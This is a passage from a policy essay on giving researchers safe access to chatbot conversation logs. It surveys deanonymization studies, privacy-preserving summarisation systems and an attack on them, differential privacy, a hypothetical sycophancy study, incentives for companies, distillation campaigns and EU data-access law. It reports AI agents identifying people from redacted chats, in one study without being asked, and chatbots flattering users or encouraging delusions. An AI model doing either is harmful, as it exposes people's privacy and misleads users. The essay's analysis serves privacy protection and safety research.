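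Like Texas, Michigan had a large store of newborns' blood spots, but it placed them under a trust, with an ethics committee and a board of community representatives to advise on how the spots were used. Milne and colleagues found little published evidence on what difference the community board had made.

The reply is that governance can limit what researchers do but can't give permission on someone else's behalf. Arizona State's ethics board had approved research on schizophrenia as well as diabetes, but the Havasupai objected because nobody had clearly asked them. A more careful board could have stopped the research, but it could not have consented on their behalf.

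Both arguments have some force, and which is stronger should depend on whether anyone could have asked the people in the data. A company can easily ask its users, so good governance is a poor reason not to. With bystanders like Daniel, asking may be impossible or harmful, and careful oversight is the best protection available.

The strongest argument for not asking users for consent is that those who agree to share their chats may be unrepresentative. A query system like Sentinel would avoid that problem when researchers need only totals. It would still use people's chats without their consent, but no outside researcher would read them. Users who object to this should be able to opt out, although the totals would then be slightly less accurate.

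## Can researchers study conversations without exposing people?

A panel that lets researchers use Rosa's chat relies on staff to hide who Daniel is. They can delete his name in seconds, but the rest of the chat might still identify him, and AI models have made it much easier to work out who he is.

### What text gives away

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each person's posts, deleted names, usernames and links, and asked the agent who the person was. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 per profile. The rate for ordinary users should be lower, since people who advertise their identity are probably easier to find than people who hide it.

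Redaction has also failed on conversations with an AI model. Anthropic had its model interview 125 scientists about how they used AI, and published redacted transcripts. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked 6 of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases revealed who had given the interview. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews and believe their agent found 9, though they couldn't confirm every match.

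The clues are more scattered in everyday chats. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people. An agent with web search combined hints about location, job, research topic and dates, and correctly named one member. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can't show how often this would happen in practice.

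A researcher using an AI agent could identify someone by accident. Ko and colleagues gave AI agents pairs of small invented datasets that had one person in common, and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified that person in 77% of cases, although nobody had asked it to. Instructing the agent to protect privacy cut this to 7%, but it also completed slightly fewer tasks.

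A chat history can reveal things its author never stated, even when nobody can identify the author. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. Of the 1.24 million messages in the full collection, 34.5% contained personal information, most often about work, education or daily habits. The median user first revealed personal information within the first 14% of their history.

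Zaman and Garimella used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to remove every message in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed each donor's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A high score means the model found most members of each group and was usually right when it assigned someone to that group.

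| Trait | Always guessing the most common answer | Simpler statistical model | Llama-3.3-70B | Where Llama went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | It placed 95% of Indians correctly but only 53% of Pakistanis |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | It recognised 89% of men but only 50% of women |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | It recognised none of the 59 people aged 45 or over |

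When the model got someone's country or gender right, it had typically settled on the answer after reading 5% of the history. Age usually took much longer. Its explanations for 600 of its guesses relied heavily on stereotypes. It associated technical subjects with men and Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people. A researcher who used such guesses to compare how a chatbot flatters men and women would put many of the women in the wrong group, so an archive should ask willing users for these details instead.

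Of the 1,057 donors, 212 Indians also shared their Google and YouTube records, so their chats can be compared with older kinds of tracking. ChatGPT chats revealed the most about age, education and voting preference, while searches revealed more about gender, religion and income.

The country score may make style look more revealing than it is. According to the paper's introduction, software removed place names and other named entities before the test, but the methods section describes that step only as part of the audit of what people disclosed. The filter for self-descriptions didn't target locations either, so a question about buses in Lagos could have stayed in. Writing in Portuguese also reveals most Brazilians' country. The donors were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their compatriots, and Zaman and Garimella tested only one model. Country, gender and age bracket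 don't identify anyone by themselves, but they narrow the pool of possible people, and a few unusual details in the chats may then be enough to identify someone.

### What each protection allows

An archive can combine several protections. They differ a good deal in how much research they permit.

| Protection | What researchers can do | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
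| Redaction | Read conversations without names or contact details | Recognition at a glance | Other details identify the person |
| Machine-written summaries of grouped conversations | See what many conversations have in common | Reading any single conversation | A private detail slips into a summary, or a summary is misleading |
| Synthetic conversations | Test code and questions | Exposure of real users, if the model that wrote the conversations never learned from theirs | The results say nothing about how often something really happens |
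| Secure research environment | Analyse real chats, and read some of them | Bulk copying | A researcher recognises someone or photographs the screen |
| Output check | Publish approved tables and text | Records leaving with the results | Two harmless results reveal something together |
| Query answered by the holder | Get totals from chats they never see | Outside access to the chats | The holder makes a mistake or leaves something out |

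In the tests by Li, Ko and Lermen, the agents identified real people from redacted conversations by searching the web for matching details. A secure environment for chats should therefore have no internet connection, and researchers should use only models that run inside it. Staff should also check any outside dataset before a researcher brings it in, because a list of names and biographies could also be used to identify people.

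Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is the best-documented system for summarising conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar conversations and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. On 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Tamkin and colleagues could not offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, because it is hard to prove anything about what free text reveals.

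In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026). They came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the aggregated answers. The Stanford team found that people handed Claude consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

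Badly worded questions were a problem because nobody could read the conversations to check the answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic also gave the summaries to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify a user and failed, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source program.

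The Imperial team worked from finished summaries. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what might happen if an attacker could also plant conversations for the system to summarise. They ran their own copy of Clio on real chats from WildChat and 100 invented medical chats. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the illness. With Claude models and 1,000 chats, the attacker succeeded in up to 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing from the known facts. The attack was much less effective on larger collections. With 100,000 chats, even an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract only 2 of the 100 illnesses, both correctly.

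Anthropic thinks this attack is possible but impractical, because it announces the sampling period only after a study, draws conversations at random from a very large number, and has staff read every summary. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. (Kairouz works at Google, which has built a competing system.) Nobody has published a test of the attack on Anthropic's live system, so the real risk is unclear. An archive could remove most of the risk by drawing each study's chats from a period that ended before anyone proposed the study.

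### How much noise does privacy need?

Differential privacy offers the guarantee that Clio lacks. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A method M for producing results satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

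The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely adding one record can make any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, no result is more than e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with the record as without it. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether the record was included.

An archive can protect a count by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution. The noise is usually near zero but occasionally much larger, and it can be positive or negative. Its scale is the most that one person can add to the count, divided by ε. The table uses ε = 0.5, with the noise scaled to protect everything a person has contributed.

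| Most conversations one person can add | Scale of the noise | Range of the noise 95% of the time | Published count if the true count is 40,000 | Published count if the true count is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 | −6 to +6 | 39,994 to 40,006 | 14 to 26 |
| 50 | 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100 | −300 to +300 | 39,700 to 40,300 | −280 to 320 |

If users ask for health advice in 40,000 conversations, adding noise of scale 100 leaves the published count accurate to within 1%. But if in 20 conversations the model told someone to stop taking prescribed medicine, then with the same noise there is a 41% chance that the published count would be below zero, and nobody could distinguish 20 cases from none.

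The archive can't solve this by using the smaller noise. For a person with 50 relevant conversations, noise of scale 2 gives an ε of 25, and e^25 is about 72 billion, which is no useful protection. Counting people instead of conversations often works better, because each person then adds at most one to the count. Urania, Google's system for summarising chats, doesn't offer that option. It protects single conversations, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users as an open problem.

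Noise can also hide problems that nobody thought to count. Urania adds noise when it groups conversations and counts keywords, then writes each summary from the most frequent keywords. As Liu and colleagues tightened the privacy settings, the share of topics it recovered from a simplified version of Clio fell from 0.723 to 0.078, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko et al., 2026) describes a successor that works better under strict settings. It deletes rare keywords because they might identify someone. If no keywords remain, a model proposes topics from its general knowledge, so the list reflects the model's predictions of what people discuss.

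This approach can work well for common uses. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04, without anyone reading a prompt. They dropped any group with fewer than 50 conversations, which left about 800 groups. That is fine for learning how shops use AI images, but a dangerous new use that appeared in only 30 conversations would have been missing from the results.

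An archive therefore needs a second way to find rare, serious harms, and that means letting a few approved people read some conversations.

### A study of flattery, from application to publication

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a chatbot agrees more often with people's false beliefs the longer they use it. Anthropic's tool isn't designed for this. Anthropic says it never analyses a specific individual's behaviour and would revisit its privacy assessment before supporting studies that follow people over time. The team applies to the archive instead.

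It asks for six months of linked chats from each of 4,000 adults who have agreed to long-term research, with dates and model versions but no names, ages or locations. It also asks that these adults have started using the chatbot at different times. If everyone had started in January, the effect of a model update in March would be hard to distinguish from the effect of two months' use.

The archive's staff check who each researcher is, whether their employer will take responsibility for them, whether they have broken data rules before, and who pays them. Everyone who passes gets training and a personal login. Staff shouldn't insist on a university post, because researchers at a non-profit like METR may be just as capable of doing the work.

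A separate panel judges the project. It could include two safety researchers, a privacy specialist, two users and a representative for bystanders. The panel asks whether the users' consent covers the study and whether less data would be enough. In this case it lets software process the full histories but lets people read only single exchanges in which a user states a belief. It excludes chats about an identifiable third person.

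The reviewers need to be independent of the companies. In its pilot, Anthropic chose groups it already knew, and its own research team made the final decision about which results to share. But the contracts limited Anthropic's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and left the groups free to publish unwelcome findings. The archive should copy those limits and give the decisions to people outside the company.

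The trustees would appoint panel members for fixed terms and pay them from money that no company could withdraw. Members would declare their shares, grants and recent jobs, stand aside where they had a conflict of interest, and publish their reasons for each decision. The company would have two weeks to comment on security and trade secrets, but it would not have a vote.

Before seeing any private chats, the team tests its method on the 837 long-term users in WildChat. Anthropic's partners also practised on WildChat, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat users make more casual and creative requests. The team therefore runs a second small test inside the secure environment.

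There, a model labels each exchange by whether the user stated something false and whether the chatbot agreed, corrected the user or did neither. "No false belief" has to be one of the options, because Anthropic warns that its tool will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one. It also warns that the tool may describe mere agreement as "uncritical sycophancy".

Two members of the team then read 600 redacted exchanges, from early and late months, to check the labels. Wang and colleagues set a similar limit in their study of health and finance chats, using the raw text only when processing, labelling or checking required it. A reader who recognises someone has to stop and tell the staff, who remove the chat.

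This reading matters because the labelling model's mistakes can distort the results. Suppose the chatbot flatters people in 5% of exchanges, and the labelling model catches 90% of those cases but also wrongly flags 3% of the honest answers. The measured rate would be 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.35%, almost 50% higher than the true figure. If the model wrongly flagged more answers because of how long-term users wrote, flattery would appear to grow when it hadn't, and the team could discover this only by reading examples.

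For the main result, software randomly picks one exchange per person per month in which the user stated a false belief. Suppose the chatbot agreed with 800 of the 4,000 people in their first month of use and 1,040 in their sixth. Each person can add one to each of six monthly counts, or six in total, so an ε of 0.5 for all six counts requires noise of scale 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12. The noise in each count would be within 36 of zero 95% of the time, so the rise of 240 would still be obvious. The result would apply only to people who voice a false belief every month, who are probably heavy users.

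Suppose the readers also find three people whose dangerous delusions the chatbot seems to have encouraged. The noise would hide a count of three, and an exact description could expose the people involved. The team would report the cases privately to the trustees, who would alert the company immediately, because only the company can contact those users. The trustees could later announce that a small number of such cases had been found and illustrate the problem with an invented conversation. They would need the users' permission to publish any real details.

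Two staff members who took no part in approving the project check everything before it is released. They release the monthly counts, the labelling questions and the code, after checking that the code contains no pasted chats. They withhold the user codes, the labelling model and any quotation that a user hasn't approved. They also look for hidden counts that readers could work out by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% medium, so one must show high.

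The company then has 30 days to point out private or secret details, and the panel settles any dispute. The company can publish a reply, but it can't change the conclusions. The labels stay in the archive so another team can check them.

All this would take time. Anthropic started working with its partners on the pilot in February 2026, and when it reported early results in August, two of the three groups hadn't finished their write-ups. It described the pilot as slow and resource-intensive, even though no outsiders read any conversations.

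### Should one archive hold everyone's chats?

A collection of conversations from several companies would be more dangerous than the same conversations kept apart, because an intruder could match one person's accounts. Someone who asks one chatbot about work and another about an affair is relying on nobody being able to connect the two. Lermen and colleagues tested account matching on public profiles. When linking Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn pages, their system found 45.1% of the true matches at a setting where 99% of the matches it reported were correct, compared with 0.1% for an older method.

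A central copy also gives thieves a second target, since the companies would keep the originals. Leaving chats with each company avoids both dangers, and new designs could make that even safer. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that uses protected hardware and differential privacy so that even the company running the chatbot would see only totals. Under such a system, however, nobody could have read the 600 exchanges or found the three people with delusions. Outsiders would also depend on each company to include all the relevant chats.

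The best arrangement probably depends on the kind of data. A central archive is reasonable for raters' judgments, which are less intimate than chats and which a trust needs to hold to check how a company trained its model. Most chats should stay with the companies, which could answer researchers' questions about common uses. For studies that require reading chats, the archive could hold those of several thousand volunteers. It could store each company's chats separately, use different user codes for each company, and delete everything after two years unless the user agreed to continue. A break-in would still be serious, but it would expose thousands of people who had accepted some risk rather than millions who had never heard of the archive.

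A small archive would miss some very rare harms. If 4,000 volunteers had 200 conversations each, the archive would hold 800,000, enough to expect about eight examples of a problem that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. To find anything much rarer, someone would have to search the companies' full logs.

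## Who would contribute, and who would free-ride?

Even a small archive would depend on the companies, because they hold the raters' judgments and only they can search their full logs for rare harms. A company that helped would have to give something up, and much of the benefit would go to everyone, including companies that contributed nothing.

### A game with five companies

Suppose each of five companies can contribute data to an archive at a cost of 10, which includes engineers' time, legal work and lost secrecy. Each contribution is worth 4 to every company, including the contributor, because others may find problems in the data that its own staff missed. A contribution therefore creates 20 of value at a cost of 10, so the five companies together do best if all contribute.

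| Companies contributing | Gain for each contributor | Gain for each non-contributor if anyone can use the archive | Gain for each non-contributor if only contributors can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | – | – |

If anyone can use the archive, contributing always leaves a company 6 worse off than holding back, since it gives up 10 and gets only 4 back from its own data. When the other four contribute, the fifth gains 10 by contributing and 16 by free-riding. If every company reasons this way, nobody contributes, just as both of Ostrom's herders overgraze.

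If only contributors can use the archive, a company benefits from joining when at least three companies take part. The companies then need to coordinate, because a company that expects only one partner will stay out. They could do this with a pledge that binds them only if at least three sign. A signatory would lose nothing if the pledge failed and would gain at least 2 if it succeeded.

A company with much more to lose wouldn't join a pledge. If the market leader lost 25 by contributing, it would have a net loss of 5 even if everyone joined. The other four companies would still gain 6 each without the leader, but researchers would have no data on the most widely used product.

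Independent researchers have no conversations to contribute, so limiting access to contributors would shut out the people the archive is for. It would also turn the archive into a pool of training data for large companies. Researchers should instead get access based on the merits of their projects, and companies that contribute should get a different reward. That reward can't be exclusive access to the findings, because researchers will publish them. The archive could test contributors' new models on conversations it keeps hidden, or privately show each company how its raters' judgments compare with everyone else's.

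These services would probably be worth less to a company than its rivals' data. If each contribution added only 2 to their value for every contributor, five companies would just break even. But if the archive could also cut the cost of contributing from 10 to 5, joining would again be worthwhile once three companies took part. Whether it could do so depends largely on why contributing is expensive.

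### Why companies hold back

Feedback is expensive. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts the annualised revenue of Mercor, which recruits people to produce and judge training data, at $2 billion in June 2026. Preference comparisons account for only part of that, but a company that has paid experts for their judgments won't want competitors to get those judgments for free.

Embarrassment is a bigger problem for companies that join early. If one company opens its records and four don't, newspapers will report only that company's faults, even if the others' faults are worse. Once most companies have joined, readers can compare them.

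Research could also create legal trouble for companies. A finding that a chatbot had encouraged many users' delusions might help a family suing the company that made it, and once the company had received the finding, it could hardly say that it didn't know.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, has become the most contentious reason to withhold logs. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. But logs contain the model's answers, so a rival could use them to train its own model.

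According to TechInformed, OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had described campaigns by seven Chinese labs in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

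In a joint advisory the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of the companies' AI development. But neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's wider AI sector relies on distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

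American companies have faced accusations of free-riding too. In 2025 Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books in bulk from shadow libraries (Fortune, 2026).

Some of the alleged distillation used ordinary people's conversations. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought chats with Claude from data vendors after apps and routing services had logged and sold their users' exchanges. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its answers, and kept exchanges for training, while Xiaomi replayed its users' sessions through Claude. Some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. Martindale notes that the trade in third-party conversations is harder to stop than direct attacks.

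A company can therefore reasonably fear that a rival would obtain an archive's logs. At four exchanges each, the small archive's 800,000 conversations would contain 3.2 million exchanges, roughly what Anthropic says Alibaba collected in a day at its peak. Anthropic also says that distillation can bring large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so the archive would still need strong protection. But a rival could get newer answers more easily by opening accounts or buying chats than by breaking into a secure research environment, so the risk of distillation is a good reason not to publish logs but a much weaker reason to refuse researchers supervised access.

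### Why companies might share anyway

Companies already share information when they face the same attackers. The NSA, CISA and FBI urged them to compare suspicious activity because distillers spread their requests across several providers to avoid detection. Anthropic told other labs about a fraud that used Claude to write messages from fake dating profiles and used other companies' models to make pictures and suggest replies.

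Companies may also have the same problems in their feedback data. If a staffing firm's instructions lead its raters to reward flattery, several of its customers could be buying feedback with the same bias. Researchers who found the bias in one company's data could warn all of them.

Outside researchers could also make a company's claims more believable. OpenAI can say that a new model flatters people less, but the public has more reason to believe researchers who were free to report the opposite. A company can't get this benefit by free-riding, because researchers can only vouch for a product whose records they have studied. Companies with good products have the most to gain. If most of them joined, customers might start to wonder what the others were hiding, but staying out looks normal while almost nobody takes part.

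### Who gains most from volunteers' feedback?

Companies have eagerly supported one shared source of feedback, Chatbot Arena, because they get something back. They supply models, and unpaid visitors supply questions and votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million of the site's contests between pairs of models, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They used the share of contests each provider's models took part in to estimate how much data that provider had received.

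| Provider or group | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models, including OpenAI's and Google's | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, which was 68 times as much as the leading academic and non-profit labs.

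Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while those from Reka, a startup, never exceeded 3.3%. Companies could also test several unreleased versions of a model at once, and Meta had 27 on the site before it launched Llama 4. When Singh and colleagues entered three versions of their own model instead of one, the share of visitors' questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

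A developer's access to data also depended on who hosted its model. A company that ran its own model received every question visitors asked it. If another firm hosted the model, the developer often had to rely on public data or request 20% of the data involving that model.

To test how training on Arena data affects performance, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. They compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the version without Arena data scored 66.5%, and the other two scored 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena data seems to have made the models better at Arena's kind of question without making them more knowledgeable.

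Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the site's operator disputed much of the study. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% in its official statistics, and that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. The two groups of open models in the table add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

Arena also said that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It pointed out that the training experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so it didn't measure a gain on Arena itself. That is a fair criticism, though the experiment still suggests the data is worth having. Arena defended showing the best models more often, saying this improves the site for visitors. It didn't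 dispute the estimates of how much data OpenAI and Google had received.

Arena has since become a large business. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million, eight months after it began selling evaluations. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, thanked users for more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. Arena's annualised revenue is therefore about $1.20 for each vote ever cast on the site.

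Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies testing unreleased models receive conversation data to help improve those models, while the public receives "a fraction" of the data. Arena removes personal details before sharing it with either group.

The biggest companies have received the most data, but they may not benefit the most from it. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and hardly needs Arena to find out what people ask. A university lab has no such users, so it would probably learn much more from the same votes. Volunteers get free use of leading models, and Angelopoulos tells them that by voting they are guiding AI towards their values. They do have some influence, but not always the kind they would want. For example, the Arena votes that Movva and colleagues studied made a reward model much less safe.

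*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposes releasing all the data so that every developer has equal access. Arena says it withholds full conversation logs partly for privacy. A secure archive could offer equal access without releasing the data, but its operators would have to decide whether to admit companies' product teams.

### What has worked elsewhere?

Arena gives companies data in return for taking part, and the companies with the most models get the most data. UK Biobank made a better deal with the companies that helped pay for genome sequencing, giving them a head start of less than a year over other researchers. A conversation archive could offer contributors early use of new tests for flattery, for example, as long as it set the date for everyone else's access in advance.

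Research-only licences restrain only people who intend to obey them. Nvidia's team replaced the ChatGPT text in its dataset as a precaution because of OpenAI's terms, but Anthropic accuses other labs of breaking its terms on a huge scale by distilling its models. A licence that forbids commercial training is therefore worth having only for data that researchers can't copy.

In genomics, funders persuaded scientists to share data quickly. In 1992 the US agencies paying for the Human Genome Project, which produced the first reference sequence of human DNA, gave laboratories six months to deposit their maps and early sequences in public databases. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the project's leaders agreed to release data daily. In *The Bermuda Triangle*, Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) trace these Bermuda Principles to biologists studying nematode worms, who had shared unfinished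 data to check its quality and coordinate their work.

Daily release also addressed fears that gene patents would hold back research, but some scientists weren't persuaded and worried about releasing poor data or losing credit for their work. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust funded 90% of the human sequencing, and countries that wanted to stay in the project had to accept the funders' daily release rule. Germany, Japan and France needed exceptions from their own data policies. Between 1998 and 2003, the project revised the rule several times to be fair to scientists who had released data before publishing papers about it.

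The Bermuda Principles applied to data that the Human Genome Project had funded. Companies that did their own sequencing continued to restrict access to their data. AI companies likewise pay for their own feedback data, so a research funder can't make them share it by threatening to withdraw grants. A government that buys chatbots for its staff might have more success if it made depositing feedback data a condition of the contract.

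Funders have power over academics who collect donated chats. Karnam and colleagues promised to delete their 300 participants' chat histories. A funder could have required them to ask participants for permission to keep the histories in a secure archive, so that other teams could use the data from those who agreed.

Levies have raised anything from a steady income to almost nothing. Companies that make flu vaccines, tests or medicines and use the World Health Organization's flu monitoring network pay a total of $28 million a year towards preparing for pandemics. According to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, the organisation identifies likely contributors with an annual questionnaire and considers what each can afford. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts the total collected at $350 million.

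The Cali Fund, which countries created under the UN's biodiversity convention, asks companies that benefit from genetic data on plants, animals and other organisms to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. But payment is voluntary, as Carbon Brief explains. A British startup made the first contribution, of $1,000, nine months after the launch, according to Eco-Business' *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. More than a year after the launch, Inf'OGM reported that the main users of the data still weren't paying. Makowska Curran (2026) estimates that the fund could raise $3.6 billion a year if every eligible company paid, and $0.9 billion with realistic voluntary uptake, but even the lower figure now looks optimistic.

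The most likely explanation for the difference is that flu manufacturers need something from the network, while companies can already get genetic data from public databases without paying. An archive of AI conversations would be in the Cali Fund's position because AI companies already have their own logs, so a voluntary levy would probably raise very little.

### Paying volunteers and keeping the archive open

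Arena's millions of visitors show that people will give feedback without pay when they get a useful service in return. Six months of private chats is much more to ask of them. Some people would donate their chats to make chatbots safer, and others would need payment, like the members of Measure Protocol's panel.

A modest flat monthly payment would be safer than paying per conversation, which would tempt people to hold conversations just for the money. The archive shouldn't pay so much that people who are short of money feel they can't refuse. Raters could receive the same kind of payment for agreeing to research, separately from their wages. Volunteers might reasonably object if a company profited from chats they had given for safety research, so the archive should promise not to license those chats for products.

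Payments to volunteers would be a small part of the archive's budget. If the archive paid 4,000 volunteers $10 a month and employed 40 people at $150,000 each, it would spend $480,000 a year on volunteers and about $6.5 million in total. Even if computing costs doubled the total to $13 million, that would be less than half of what flu manufacturers pay each year. A levy at the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1% of revenue would cover the $13 million if the AI companies' combined revenue reached $13 billion.

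Researchers' fees couldn't raise that much. At UK Biobank's top rate of £9,000 for three years, 500 researchers paying separately would bring in £1.5 million a year. The fees would also keep out the small non-profits that the archive should welcome. Philanthropic grants could pay for the first few years, when the archive has few contributors and little to show them. After that, a levy on AI companies would be fairer, since their products create the need for the research. As a useful safeguard, the flu scheme also has independent experts review the projects that the companies' money pays for.

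Paying the levy shouldn't excuse a company from contributing data, or the company with the most to hide could simply pay. A contributor could deduct the cost of preparing its data from the levy, up to a limit. This would make contributing cheaper without giving the contributor any of its rivals' records.

### Would sharing speed up capabilities too?

Some people who support safety research might still oppose the archive because developers can use the same feedback to make models more capable. Comparisons that help researchers understand why raters liked a flattering answer can also help developers train models to please raters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives this objection some support because it reports that a small model's win rate more than doubled when most of its training examples came from Arena.

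That gain didn't extend to general knowledge, however, and the largest developers already have their own feedback. Sharing would mostly help their smaller competitors catch up, and a leading company that saw them getting closer might spend less time on safety tests. But these competitors can already train on public collections, and an archive that kept its records and research models inside a secure environment would add little to what they have.

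Logs of models solving difficult technical problems are more worrying to share than judgments about tone. Anthropic says that a model distilled from a more advanced one can help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning ability carrying over between subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, but the concern is plausible. Researchers studying flattery or emotional dependence don't need long records of models writing software, so the archive could leave those out, along with the models' private reasoning.

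Published findings are harder to control. If researchers report which phrases make users trust an answer, a company could use the result to help people judge answers better or to keep them talking longer. The panel could ask a team to leave out details that would mainly help someone manipulate users. It shouldn't suppress the finding itself, because companies can run the same analysis on their own logs without telling anyone.

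The objection applies most strongly to the contributors-only archive in the game. Companies would join to get one another's data, and they would be easier to recruit the more that data improved their products. An archive limited to safety tests and comparisons of raters' judgments would speed up capabilities less, but companies would also have less reason to join.

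## Can the law secure access for researchers?

If joining an archive is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide will probably stay out, so its supporters may want governments to make access compulsory. The European Union has gone furthest in doing this. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, lets researchers apply for non-public data held by the largest platforms and search engines. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought ChatGPT under these rules. But ChatGPT qualified because of its search function, and its new duties don't start until January 2027. Researchers who had applied for other companies' data were still waiting for it in mid-September.

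### How Article 40 works

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 40 DSA*, gives researchers two ways to get data. Those who study "systemic risks" in the EU can ask a company directly for data that anyone can already see on its service. This helps little with chats, which are mostly private. For private data, researchers have to apply to a regulator.

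Researchers must meet seven conditions to get access. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can keep the data secure, that they need the data they request, and that they will use it only to study systemic risks or the company's efforts to reduce them. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. "Research organisation" includes non-profit institutes whose main purpose is research, so a group like METR could probably qualify. Researchers outside the EU can qualify too, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

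The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator where the company has its EU base makes the decision. OpenAI's EU base is in Ireland, so its regulator should be Coimisiún na Meán, which already oversees most of the large platforms. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that lists the data, the deadline and the conditions of access.

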